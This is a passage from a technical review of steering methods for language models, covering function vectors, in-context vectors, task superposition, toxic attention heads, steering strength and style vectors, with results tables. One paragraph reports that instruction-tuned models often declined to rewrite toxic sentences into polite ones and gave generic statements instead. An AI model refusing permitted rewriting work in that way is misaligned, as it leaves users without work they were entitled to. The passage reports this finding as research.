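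On a few tasks, the composed vector beats the demonstrations. GPT-J names the last country's capital in 60% of cases with the composed vector and only 32% with ten demonstrations. It must therefore be able to retrieve many capitals that it fails to name after demonstrations, so its main difficulty seems to be inferring the compound task from the examples, which the composed vector avoids. Perhaps GPT-J infers the three simpler tasks more reliably, but the comparison doesn't include its accuracy on them.

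The results for capitals vary widely across models, at 60%, 37% and 94%. The low score of Llama 2 13B is the clearest failure of the parallelogram in the table. This model reaches 86% with demonstrations and 73% with the extracted vector, so it can do the task and has a good vector for it, but the formula gives a worse one.

The composed vector for French scores only 6%, 12% and 17%, although the models reach 45%, 75% and 84% with demonstrations. The extracted vector is also poor, scoring only 13% in Llama 2 70B, whose French vector was already weak on single words. In that model, the largest, the low composed score probably reflects a problem with function vectors for translation rather than with adding them. In the two smaller models, the formula also lowers the score, because the composed vector scores less than half as much as the extracted one.

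Both vectors also fail on the past tense in GPT-J and Llama 2 13B, where they score below 30%, while the models score about 90% or more with demonstrations. In Llama 2 70B, both vectors exceed 90%. A low score for the composed vector is therefore evidence against addition only where the extracted vector does clearly better, which happens in four of the 24 cases.

All eight tasks target the last item in the list, which is also closest to the answer. A capitals vector extracted from prompts with a single country might make a model name the last country's capital simply because that country is nearest. Todd and colleagues' tables don't include this control, or any composition that moves from the last item to the first, so it is unclear how much the "last" part of the composed vector contributes.

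### Whether choosing a word and transforming it are separate

Todd and colleagues suggest that the sums may work because choosing a word from the context and transforming it are different parts of a language task. Function vectors might trigger one mechanism that finds the word and another that changes it, so one vector could hold both instructions without them interfering with each other.

The results fit this explanation but are a weak test of it, because every compound task in the table combines one choice with one transformation. Todd and colleagues did not chain two transformations, such as finding an antonym and then translating it. If the explanation is right, adding vectors should work less well for tasks of that kind. The explanation also doesn't account for Llama 2 13B's low score on capitals, since the compound task has the same structure in every model.

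Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, instead started with prompts that demonstrate a compound task and looked for its parts. For example, the demonstrations for "antonym, then capitalize" turn "fast" into "Slow" without showing the word "slow". They averaged the last token's state over 100 such prompts and copied the average into zero-shot prompts for each step alone, choosing the best layer for each step.

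The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B as a percentage of the improvement that five demonstrations of the single step would bring.

| Compound task | Recovered for the first step | Recovered for the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the last item, name its capital | 44 | 98 |
| Choose the last item, give its first letter | 29 | 101 |
| Choose the adjective, give its antonym | 38 | 94 |
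| Give the antonym, translate it into Spanish | 91 | 45 |
| Give the antonym, capitalize it | 92 | 24 |
| Name the capital, write it in lower case | 88 | 49 |

The state from a compound prompt evidently holds a usable signal for both steps, though one signal is always much weaker. The upper three tasks combine a choice with a transformation, and the signal for the choice is weaker each time. The lower three combine two transformations, which can be separated about as well. This counts against the idea that models separate two steps only when one is a choice and the other is a transformation.

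However, copying a whole state is a different intervention from adding a vector, and the best layer may differ between the two steps of a compound task. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* reports an experiment that suggests it does, in which models could read the demonstrations only up to a certain layer. With an early cutoff, four models tended to give the answer to a single step, such as "slow" for "fast". With a later cutoff, they switched to the full answer, "Slow". The researchers conclude that the models learn the two steps at different depths. If so, adding two vectors at the same layer is a compromise, and a poor choice of layer could be one reason why some sums fail.

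### London, Angleterre or Londres

Adding a vector for naming capitals to a vector for translating into French could reasonably have at least two results when the model is given the query "England". The model might answer either "London" or "Angleterre", each of which is right for one of the tasks. Or it might answer "Londres", the French name of the capital, which requires applying one function to the output of the other.

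Adding two vectors from the same task, such as two built from demonstrations of capitals, might only strengthen the signal for that task. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest this, since doubling a vector sometimes raised accuracy on its original task. If addition instead applied one function after another, a doubled antonym vector should turn "hot" into "cold" and then back into "hot".

"Addition" can mean mixing tasks, chaining them, or accumulating evidence for one of them. Success at one is a poor predictor of success at the others.

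### Mixing tasks in one prompt or one vector

In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts containing demonstrations of several tasks in random order. One prompt had 80 additions, with 20 answers each in numerals, English, French and Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B gave one of the four right answers a probability of 52% and each of the others between 11% and 22%. The researchers call this "task superposition".

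The models didn't follow the proportions of the demonstrations exactly. On these additions, Llama 3 was biased toward numerals and Qwen 1.5 72B toward English words. When the demonstrations gave either the first or the last letter of a word, in upper or lower case, all the models gave the last letter almost no probability. Among Qwen 1.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones generally had more of the right answers among their most probable outputs and followed the proportions more closely.

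Task superposition doesn't require training on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to return the character at one of eight positions in a string, and each training prompt demonstrated only one position. They then tested the model on prompts in which half the demonstrations returned the second character and half the sixth. The model gave each answer a probability of about one half.

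They also prove that a seven-layer transformer can perform several tasks in this way. In their construction, the model applies each of its tasks to every demonstration, records which task gives the right answer, and averages the records. It then weights the tasks' predictions for the query by these averages. Trained models may use another method, however.

To study the vectors, Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors in Llama 3 8B by the method of Hendel and colleagues. Vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the single tasks when plotted in two dimensions, and their position followed the proportions of the demonstrations. The researchers then made their own mixtures:

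v(λ) = λ × v(task 1) + (1 − λ) × v(task 2), with λ between 0 and 1

In one pair of tasks, the model copied either the first or the second of two numbers, and in another it translated numbers into German or Italian. As λ changed, the model shifted probability from one task's answer to the other's, often giving some to both at intermediate values. A mixed vector can therefore produce task superposition without any demonstrations in the prompt.

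Averaging two task vectors reproduces the effect of a mixed prompt only in part, though. With mixed vectors, the model gave more probability to irrelevant outputs, and its answers followed λ less regularly. The problem was largest in translation, where irrelevant outputs together received a large share of the probability, although the German and Italian answers usually remained the two most probable. The average must therefore leave out something in a mixed prompt that contributes to the model's behaviour.

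The weights in this formula add up to one, and the result replaces the old state instead of being added to it. This keeps the new state roughly in the range the model normally produces. Adding two task vectors that point in similar directions would give a state about twice the usual size, so these results don't carry over directly to sums of function vectors.

A mixture also makes alternative answers likely, rather than a compound one. Once a model has written the first token of one answer, it usually continues with that task, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". In the England example, a mixed vector would make "London" and "Angleterre" likely answers, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it would do the same for the compound answer, "Londres".

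### Applying one function to the output of another

To reach "Londres", the model has to either find "London" and translate it or find "Angleterre" and name its capital. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied 18 tasks with this two-step structure, such as giving the Spanish translation of a word's antonym or the birth year of a film's director. They examined the model's internal computation on ordinary prompts with ten demonstrations and did not add vectors for the two steps. Their results are still relevant because a vector can only trigger a computation the model can perform.

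Models often can't chain two steps they can perform separately. Among queries for which a model gets each step right, the compositionality gap is the share for which it gets the compound answer wrong. In Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. On a sample of four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in Llama 3 1B to 39% in the 405B model, which did no better than the 70B model.

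The gap was smaller for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The figures without written reasoning are the relevant ones here, because a function vector acts on a model that answers immediately.

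Khandelwal and Pavlick also used the logit lens to check whether the intermediate answer appears inside the model. In Llama 3 3B, the English antonym appeared clearly in the middle layers before its Spanish translation did. For films, the director's name never appeared, even when the model gave the right birth year, so the model apparently mapped the film directly to the year.

For each task, the researchers fitted a single fixed offset from the input word's vector to the final answer's vector. The better this offset worked, the less trace there was of an intermediate answer, and the fit explained 65% of the variation between tasks. A model may therefore compute a chain step by step only if it has not learned a direct way to get from the input to the answer.

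This suggests that adding vectors can affect two compound tasks differently even when the tasks have the same formal structure. If the model works out an antonym before translating it, a translation vector has an intermediate word to act on. But if the model goes from a film to its director's birth year without first identifying the director, a "birth year" vector may have no director to act on. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* doesn't test this prediction.

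In an experiment that comes close to a test with vectors, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied a state from a prompt for German antonyms into a prompt for Spanish antonyms of a different word. The model then became more likely to give the Spanish antonym of the first prompt's word. The copied state must have held the English antonym, which the model then translated into Spanish for the second prompt's task. The German antonym also became more likely, so the state may also have held the finished answer or a function vector for German.

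Chaining tasks by adding their vectors is also difficult when the order of the steps matters. Adding 10 to 699 and then doubling gives 1,418, while doubling first and then adding 10 gives 1,408. The sum of the two vectors is the same either way, so it doesn't specify which step comes first. Todd and colleagues' list tasks avoid this problem. Choosing the last country and naming its capital gives "Paris", and so does naming all the capitals and choosing the last. Similarly, the answer to "hot" is "froid" whether the model finds the antonym before or after translating into French.

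### Adding an antonym vector to a translation vector

In *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the test that was missing in 2023 by adding together vectors for two transformations. They optimised each vector on ten input-output pairs, rather than extracting it from a model's activations on demonstrations. The optimisation finds the vector that makes the right answers most probable when added at the last token. It also penalises large entries and the use of many attention heads, which limits overfitting to the ten pairs.

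They placed all the vectors at layer 4 of Llama 3 8B so that they could add vectors for different tasks. They then compared the sum with a new vector that they optimised on ten examples of the compound task. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected word and, in brackets, the percentage that GPT-4 accepted.

| Compound task | Sum of two vectors | Vector optimised for the compound task |
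|---|---|---|
| French antonym | 32.4 (73.1) | 55.1 (89.6) |
| German antonym | 23.7 (31.2) | 54.6 (72.4) |
| French synonym | 64.4 (85.2) | 76.8 (93.7) |
| German synonym | 60.1 (90.1) | 78.0 (98.4) |

The synonym results are weaker evidence, although they look better. "Grand" is a translation of both "big" and "large", so a model that only translates "big" into French may also give the expected answer for its synonym. The scores fit this explanation: with the synonym vector alone, the model gives the expected English synonym only 34.9% of the time, but with the sum it gives the expected French one 64.4% of the time. Ruling this out would require testing the translation vector alone on the French synonym task.

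For antonyms, translation alone gives the wrong answer, so the sum has to convey both steps. The antonym vector alone scores 51.4%, and the French and German vectors score 79.5% and 62.0%. If errors in the two steps were independent, chaining them would give about 41% for French and 32% for German. The sums reach 32.4% and 23.7%, roughly three-quarters of those estimates. The comparison is rough because the words differ between the tests. A vector optimised for the compound task does better than the chaining estimate.

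Two transformations can therefore share one vector, which weakens the view that sums work only for a choice combined with a transformation. But Nguyen and colleagues designed their vectors to act at the same layer, and the vectors for extracted tasks may not have this advantage. The scores for French antonyms also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The evidence suggests that activation space contains vectors for which this kind of addition works, but it does not show that function vectors taken from attention heads are among them.

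The comparison with prompting in the same experiments is not reliable. Prompting with ten demonstrations gave exact-match scores of 0% on French, antonyms and synonyms. Models of this size normally do well on such tasks, so the prompts or the scoring were probably at fault. The comparison between summed and optimised vectors doesn't depend on those scores.

In models that also process images, adding vectors can combine two conditions on one object. *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models* (Shi, Wei and Inoue, 2026) added vectors for attributes such as colour and shape. Over ten pairs of attributes in artificial scenes, Idefics 8B averaged about 67% with the sum, 69% with a vector from demonstrations of the pair, and 39% with a sum of randomly chosen attribute vectors. This is an easier test than a chain of functions, because queries such as "red cube" already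 name both attributes and neither condition depends on the other's result.

### Adding up the demonstrations of one task

A function vector is itself a sum. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how much each demonstration in a prompt contributes to the vector. They calculated a separate vector for each prompt instead of averaging the heads' outputs over many prompts.

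They then isolated the contribution of each demonstration. For demonstration i, they blocked the last token's attention to everything except that demonstration and the query, and extracted a vector v(i) from what remained. Finally, they looked for weights that would rebuild the vector of the full prompt:

v(full prompt) ≈ w(1) × v(1) + w(2) × v(2) + … + w(n) × v(n)

The weights depend on a demonstration's position and are the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones and explained at least 87.5% of their variation. Adding the rebuilt vectors to zero-shot prompts recovered most of the real vectors' effect on accuracy. Larger Gemma 2 models and three Llama 3 models gave similar results.

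A single set of weights might have failed to fit many prompts, because an attention head calculates its weights anew for each prompt, and hiding one demonstration can change the weights of all the others. The result therefore doesn't follow simply from the fact that a head's output is always a weighted sum. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from mismatched contributions, the fit was worse. Even so, vectors from demonstrations of one task are likely to resemble one another, which makes a close fit easier than it would be for vectors from different tasks.

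The weights do change when some demonstrations are more informative than others. In a prompt for the past tense, "let: let" is ambiguous because the task could also be to copy the word, while "make: made" rules out copying. Wang and colleagues built prompts with ten demonstrations, only three of them unambiguous. In the normal model, those three received 61% of the heads' attention to demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information, the three received 32%, close to the 30% they would get if attention were spread evenly.

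So a demonstration that comes after others doesn't contribute the same amount as it would alone. To find out how the exchange of information improves the vector, Wang and colleagues separated its effect on where the heads attend from its effect on what they copy. Let F(a, c) be the best accuracy that the resulting vector achieves. Set a to 1 if the heads' attention reflects the exchange and to 0 if it doesn't, and set c in the same way for the copied content. The contribution of attention is then

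½ × [F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½ × [F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

This is the gain from better attention, averaged over both settings of the content. It was usually larger than the corresponding gain from better content, and more often positive. Better content sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The demonstrations therefore improve the vector mostly by directing the heads to the informative examples, whose contributions the heads then add up.

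Wang and colleagues suggest that the same addition could explain task superposition. If a prompt contains demonstrations of two tasks, the heads may add both signals without selecting one, and any competition would occur in later layers. This is plausible, but none of their prompts mixed demonstrations of two tasks. If the suggestion is correct, a sum such as Last-Capital would resemble something the heads already produce, and its success would depend mainly on whether the later layers can carry out both instructions together.

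## In-context vectors and function vectors on the same tasks

The vectors in the previous sections were mostly used for tasks with one-word answers. In-context vectors were developed to change the style or tone of whole sentences. The original studies of the two methods used different tasks, so we can't tell from their scores which method is better at what. In 2024, Brumley and colleagues ran both methods on the same tasks and found that each was better at the kind of task it was designed for.

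### Four precise tasks and two shifts in behaviour

The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Brumley and colleagues say there were seven tasks but list six. Four are precise: giving a word's antonym or synonym, capitalizing its first letter, and naming a country's capital. The other two are shifts in behaviour. In detoxification, the model should answer a toxic sentence with a harmless one, and in sentiment transfer, it should follow a negative sentence with a positive one.

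For detoxification, GPT-4 wrote a respectful version of each of the most toxic sentences in ParaDetox, a public collection of toxic sentences with polite rewrites. For sentiment transfer, it shortened 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews and then rewrote them as positive ones.

Every zero-shot prompt put the word or sentence after "Q:", followed by "A:". The original work on in-context vectors had added the word "Paraphrase:" to such prompts, but Brumley and colleagues left it out so that any change would come from the vector alone. The prompts therefore had no instruction to rewrite the sentence, and the scoring didn't measure whether the model did so. One classifier tested the output for safety and another for positive sentiment, so a harmless remark about something else counted as a successful detoxification. On the precise tasks, the first word of the output had to match the right answer.

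Function vectors won on all four precise tasks, although in-context vectors also generally improved on the unaltered model. In-context vectors won on both behavioural tasks. The paper prints exact scores for three of the six tasks, in per cent:

| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize | 28.8 | 97.1 | 66.5 |
| Detoxification | 67.2 | 40.5 | 96.2 |
| Sentiment transfer | 23.8 | 15.4 | 86.5 |

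The function vector for sentiment made positive continuations rarer, the opposite of the intended effect. It also lowered the average score on detoxification, but the standard deviation was 33 points, so its effect there is unclear.

The behavioural scores in the table overstate how well the in-context vectors work, because they come from a version that often produced broken text. The main comparison used another version, which steered somewhat less strongly but still beat the function vectors. The paper is also inconsistent about which model produced the detoxification scores, naming the base Llama 2 7B in one place and Pythia 6.9B in another. However, *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) also found a large effect, with in-context vectors lowering the toxicity score of Llama 2 7B on ParaDetox from 71.6 to 39.5.

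The split is plausibly due to how much the right answer depends on the query. A vector that makes the same words more likely after every query can't produce the right antonym for each one, but it can produce praise after any review, which is enough for the sentiment task. In one example, a customer complains about a car rental, and the steered model replies with "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" The reply counts as correct, though it keeps almost nothing of the complaint.

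### The retest in natural text

Brumley and colleagues also tested the precise tasks in sentences from Todd and colleagues' collection, using the same vectors as before. Accuracy generally fell for both methods. Function vectors still did considerably better than the unaltered model on all four tasks. In-context vectors remained effective on some tasks, but on others they did little or no better than the unaltered model.

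Both kinds of vector came from texts in the question-and-answer layout, so the layout alone can't explain why one transferred better. A more likely reason is that the two methods record the model's state at different points. A function vector uses head outputs at the colon before the answer, where the model is about to apply the task. An in-context vector uses the state at the end of the text, after the model has read the answer. The difference between "big: small" and "big: (random words)" may reflect the words just read more than how to find an antonym. Brumley and colleagues did not test this.

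They suggest instead that a single direction taken from the whole activation space is unlikely to contain the detailed mechanism of a precise task. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors and the vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* are evidence against this as a general rule, because they also come from the whole state and work on antonyms and capitals. However, they are taken from the state before the answer, as function vectors are.

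### Summed indirect effect as a predictor

To explain why function vectors succeed on some tasks and fail on others, Brumley and colleagues took the 20 most influential heads for each task and added up their indirect effects:

S(task) = IE(head 1) + IE(head 2) + … + IE(head 20)

Function vectors did better on tasks with a higher sum. The sum was high for capitals and low for detoxification. Brumley and colleagues conclude that a function vector works only if a small set of heads has a large effect on the task, and that detoxification has no such set.

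The correlation rests on only six tasks. Much of it could come from the contrast between the two behavioural tasks, which have low sums and poor function vectors, and the other four. The measure may also be unsuited to behaviour, because it depends on the probability of one right answer. A rude sentence has many polite versions that begin with different words, so a head could make the model much more polite while hardly raising the probability of the version in the dataset.

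An ablation shows that function vectors hold some information about behaviour. Adding the vector at a middle layer, later than the usual one, raised average performance on the behavioural tasks by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers raised performance by up to 21.36%. On precise tasks, every change to where the vector was added lowered accuracy.

The result for one layer shows the effect of location alone, since the strength stayed the same. With two layers, the vector is added twice, so part of the larger gain may come from the greater total strength. Adding the vector at more than two layers began to make the text incoherent. In the table above, function vectors average 28% over the two behavioural tasks. If the best gain is in percentage points and applies to these scores, it would raise the average to about 49%, barely above the unaltered model's 45%.

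Brumley and colleagues found that in-context vectors, by contrast, always steered less well when added to fewer layers, and they suggest that broad behaviour may need a more invasive intervention. But Chytas and Singh subtracted a single vector, the average state for toxic sentences, at layer 16 alone, and this lowered toxicity slightly more than in-context vectors did.

### Later searches for toxic heads

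Two later studies found small sets of heads that do affect toxicity. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, looked for heads in Mistral 7B whose outputs they could largely rebuild from the directions the model uses to produce toxic words, then reversed the sign of those outputs. With 32 heads, about 3% of the total, the number of toxic responses fell to 66% of its original level on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Reversing the outputs of 32 random heads from the same layers gave 113% and 95%.

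*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chose which heads to steer by estimating how far each head's output is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. Steering 5 to 36 heads in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters lowered the average toxicity score on ParaDetox by 10 to 23%, depending on the model. A simpler method, which chose heads by how well a classifier could detect toxicity from their outputs, also lowered the score in all four models, but by less.

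So toxicity is at least partly localised in heads, which weakens Brumley and colleagues' explanation but doesn't refute it. A head that helps produce swear words is different from one that infers from examples that the answer should be polite. Function vectors need the second kind, and neither study looked for it.

Some precise tasks are also exceptions to the explanation. When Da Silva and colleagues built function vectors for naming capitals in Mistral 7B, the vectors had no real effect until they included 128 heads, and they kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translation from English into other languages also needed more heads than most tasks. A vector can evidently capture a precise task even when the task depends on a large part of the model.

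### How much the examples matter

The scores of in-context vectors depend heavily on the examples used to build them. For capitalization, Brumley and colleagues first followed the original method, using five pairs of texts, each containing a negative and a positive example of the task. The resulting vector scored 25.9%, slightly below the unaltered model. They then put the texts into the question-and-answer layout, with random words as the wrong answer, and the score rose to 66.5%.

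On the behavioural tasks, the second format caused the broken text mentioned above even at low strengths, so they returned to the original format. No single format worked best for both kinds of task. Vectors made from different examples had very different effects on sentiment, even when the format, number of examples and strength were the same.

The formula for the in-context vector, which maximises the average of (r · d)², may explain how this can happen. Suppose two pairs of texts give the differences d = (1, 0) and (0, 1). For any direction r = (a, b) of length 1, the average is (a² + b²)/2 = 1/2, so every direction is equally good. If a third pair has the difference (1, 0), the best direction is (1, 0). Replacing that third pair with one whose difference is (0, 1) turns the vector by 90 degrees, to (0, 1). If all the differences point roughly the same way, another example changes the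 vector little.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) supports this account with experiments on a related method. Steering had the intended effect on average with all seven prompt types, but the effect on individual inputs varied widely and was often the opposite of the intended one. Steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in more similar directions. Measuring that similarity could therefore help identify a poor vector before it is used.

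### Repetitive text at high strength

To measure fluency, Brumley and colleagues used generation entropy, a weighted average of the entropies of the word pairs and word triples in a text. For word pairs, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of each distinct pair. A text with eight different pairs has an entropy of 3 bits. If it only alternates between two pairs, the entropy is 1 bit. Very short texts also score low, because they contain few pairs.

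The best vectors of both kinds usually had little effect on fluency, but in-context vectors ruined the text when the strength was too high. The highest usable strength varied so much between tasks that no single strength suited them all, and some tasks showed no clear improvement until the strength was fairly high. When the text broke down, entropy on sentiment transfer fell from 3.52 to 2.37. One output was almost entirely line breaks and the label "A:", and another kept repeating "However, the law".

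For that version, Brumley and colleagues scored only outputs with an entropy above 2.0, and they kept a vector if at least 60% of its outputs passed. The 86.5% for sentiment is therefore a share of only the outputs that passed, and up to 40% may have been excluded as too repetitive.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why high strengths have this effect. A transformer normalises its state before each layer, so the later layers respond much more to the state's direction than to its length. As the strength grows, the added vector determines more of that direction. In the limit, the prediction no longer depends on the prompt, and a few tokens dominate.

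Adding the same vector to the states of different prompts can make them nearly parallel if the vector is strong enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. The states (0.3, −0.5, 2.0) and (−1, 1, −2) point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.94. Adding the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) to both at strength 2 raises the similarity to −0.09. At strength 20, the similarity is 0.98, which leaves the later layers little information to distinguish the prompts. The rescaling step of in-context vectors doesn't undo this, because it leaves the direction of each state unchanged.

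Their proof covers a vector added at one layer, but tests on eleven models showed the same pattern. As the strength increased, most tokens related to the target concept became more likely and then less likely, while a few kept becoming more likely. Sometimes the dominant token was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated. The best range of strengths lies before most of the related tokens become less likely, and it depends on the prompt, which is consistent with Brumley and colleagues' difficulty in finding one good strength.

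Low toxicity scores can hide this damage. Wang and colleagues varied the strength on ParaDetox and had GPT-4o mini rate fluency on a three-point scale. Perplexity measures how poorly the unaltered model predicts the text, so higher perplexity means stranger text.

| Model | Heads steered | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 13.97 | 1.28 |
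| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.88 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.47 | 1.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.76 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 7B | 72 | 5 | 0.411 | 12.56 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 7B | 72 | 10 | 0.439 | 17.11 | 1.88 |

The second and fourth rows have the lowest toxicity, but their text is too incoherent to be useful. Doubling the strength in Qwen made the text stranger without making it less toxic.

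Steering fewer tokens may reduce the damage. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with a fixed probability instead of steering all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. Their vectors come from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's state into many separate features. An obvious next step would be to test this method with in-context vectors, which are normally added to every token at every layer.

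### Strength tuned for only one method

Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength and number of examples for in-context vectors but left function vectors at their standard settings. Function vectors still did better on the precise tasks, which makes that result more convincing. The lack of tuning makes the gap on the behavioural tasks harder to interpret, especially since the ablation shows that the standard layer was a poor choice there.

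They left the strength alone because their attempts to vary it gave incoherent text. Da Silva and colleagues later showed that tuning can help a great deal. At standard settings, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy of five demonstrations in 20% of the combinations of model and task. After a search over strengths and numbers of heads, they did so in 52%. This improvement is compatible with the earlier incoherent text because Da Silva and colleagues scored only the most probable next token, not the fluency of longer text. They also chose the best settings on the test words, so the 52% is optimistic. None of their tasks involved behaviour, so whether tuning would close the gap on detoxification or sentiment remains open.

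As Da Silva and colleagues point out, the 2024 comparison covers only two mid-sized models. Nearly all of its results come from Llama 2 7B, and it uses only two tasks to represent behaviour in general. At least one test on newer models also found the in-context vector weak on a precise task. In Xiong and colleagues' English-to-French test, the vector had no effect on any of four models.

Brumley and colleagues conclude that neither method can replace in-context learning in general. But their baseline is the model given only the query, and they report no scores with intact demonstrations. On capitalization, a function vector reaches 97.1%, so demonstrations could add little. For the two behavioural tasks, the experiment can't show whether a few polite or positive examples in the prompt would have worked as well as the in-context vector.

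## Steering style and toxicity by vector or by prompt

The obvious alternative to a politeness vector is a prompt that asks for politeness or gives a few examples of it. Sheng Liu and colleagues claimed in their paper's title that in-context vectors make in-context learning "more effective and controllable". In their 2024 retest, Brumley and colleagues couldn't check this claim on detoxification or sentiment because they had no prompt baseline. Later studies have compared vectors with prompts on the same model, though mostly using other kinds of vector.

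### Three ways for a rewrite to fail

Suppose a model should make the sentence "Your stupid plan will eat up the whole budget" polite, for example as "I'm worried that your plan will use up the whole budget". It can fail by staying rude, by dropping the warning about the budget, or by producing broken text. A fair test therefore has to measure style, meaning and fluency. A classifier usually scores the style. The score for meaning is the cosine similarity between vectors that another model computes for the original and the rewrite. Perplexity is a common measure of fluency.

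Detoxification studies often multiply the three scores for each sentence, so that a complete failure on one of them gives zero. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the product picks out the good rewrite much more clearly than the average does:

| Output | Polite | Meaning | Fluent | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your stupid plan will eat up the whole budget" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
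| "Thank you for your wonderful plan!" | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| "Plan kindly kindly budget please please" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "I'm worried that your plan will use up the whole budget" | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.9 |

A language model can also act as the judge, but the wording of its instructions matters. *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) includes one prompt in which 5 means very high preservation of content and another in which 1 means identical content. Confusing the two scales would give better ratings to outputs that lose more of the original meaning.

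### What examples in the prompt achieve

On ParaDetox, examples in the prompt mainly help a model keep the meaning of the original text. *GPT-DETOX* (2024) reports that adding examples raised the similarity score by more than 11% compared with zero-shot prompting, while style accuracy and fluency fell slightly. The joint score rose, and with the best way of choosing examples it was 9 and 10 percentage points higher than the scores of two earlier detoxification models.

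*GPT-DETOX* didn't test a vector, but its result suggests a possible weakness of using one. The pair of sentences about the budget shows how much of the original should stay. Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's removes much of what they share, so the resulting direction may contain little information about what to keep.

Prompting can also fail on this task. *DetoxLLM* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models often declined to rewrite toxic sentences and produced generic statements instead. Three examples in the prompt made refusals less common but didn't eliminate them. Refusals are polite and fluent, so they score poorly only on preserving meaning. The outputs also shared few words with the reference rewrites, but this is weaker evidence of failure because most rude sentences have many good polite versions.

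A vector method has beaten examples on qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, trained one vector θ for each quality, together with a gate G that sets its strength separately for every token:

h becomes h + G(1) × θ(1) + … + G(T) × θ(T), where G(t) = σ(w(t) · h + b(t))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training determines w and b. In the sentence about the plan, a gate for toxicity should open at "stupid" and stay nearly closed at "budget", whereas an in-context vector pushes both words with the same strength.

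With Llama 3.1 8B, the gated vectors won 67.6% of comparisons with in-context learning and 71.6% of comparisons with inference-time intervention, an earlier method that steers all tokens equally. In-context learning therefore did slightly better against the gated vectors than this simpler vector method did, which suggests that the gain came from the training and the gates. In-context vectors have neither training nor gates, so the results give little support to the original claim for them.

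Eshraghi and colleagues compared steering with vectors from sparse autoencoders to prompting with a carefully written instruction. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B had to continue texts from a collection designed to provoke toxic language. In both models, steering about half of the tokens or fewer reduced toxicity more than the instruction did. Steering also did better than prompting in three of four tests where the continuation had to express fear or sadness, but prompting did better for sadness in Gemma.

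The comparison probably favours the vectors, because Eshraghi and colleagues calibrated the steering strength beforehand and the models, judging by their names, seem to be base versions, which aren't specifically trained to follow instructions. The models were also continuing texts, so the test can't show whether steering would preserve a sentence's meaning when rewriting it.

### Style vectors against a one-sentence instruction

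In-context vectors need pairs of texts with similar content. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, avoided this requirement by averaging over large collections of unpaired texts:

v(style) = average state for texts in that style − average state for texts in the other styles

They took the texts from restaurant reviews, Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and Shakespeare with modern translations. They added the vectors at layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned model, while it answered 99 questions. Fifty of the questions were factual, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 left room for opinion or description.

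The vectors hardly changed the factual answers, but on the other questions they shifted sentiment and emotion in the intended direction. Konen and colleagues' prompt baseline instead added a sentence such as "Write the answer in a positive manner". This had a minimal effect on sentiment but a much stronger one on emotion. Alpaca could evidently follow such an instruction for some styles, so a different wording might have worked better for sentiment.

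The vectors also reflected the subject of the texts they came from. When asked about a typical family's day in 1980, Alpaca with the positive-review vector described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a great variety of dinners. An instruction to be positive doesn't have this association with restaurants.

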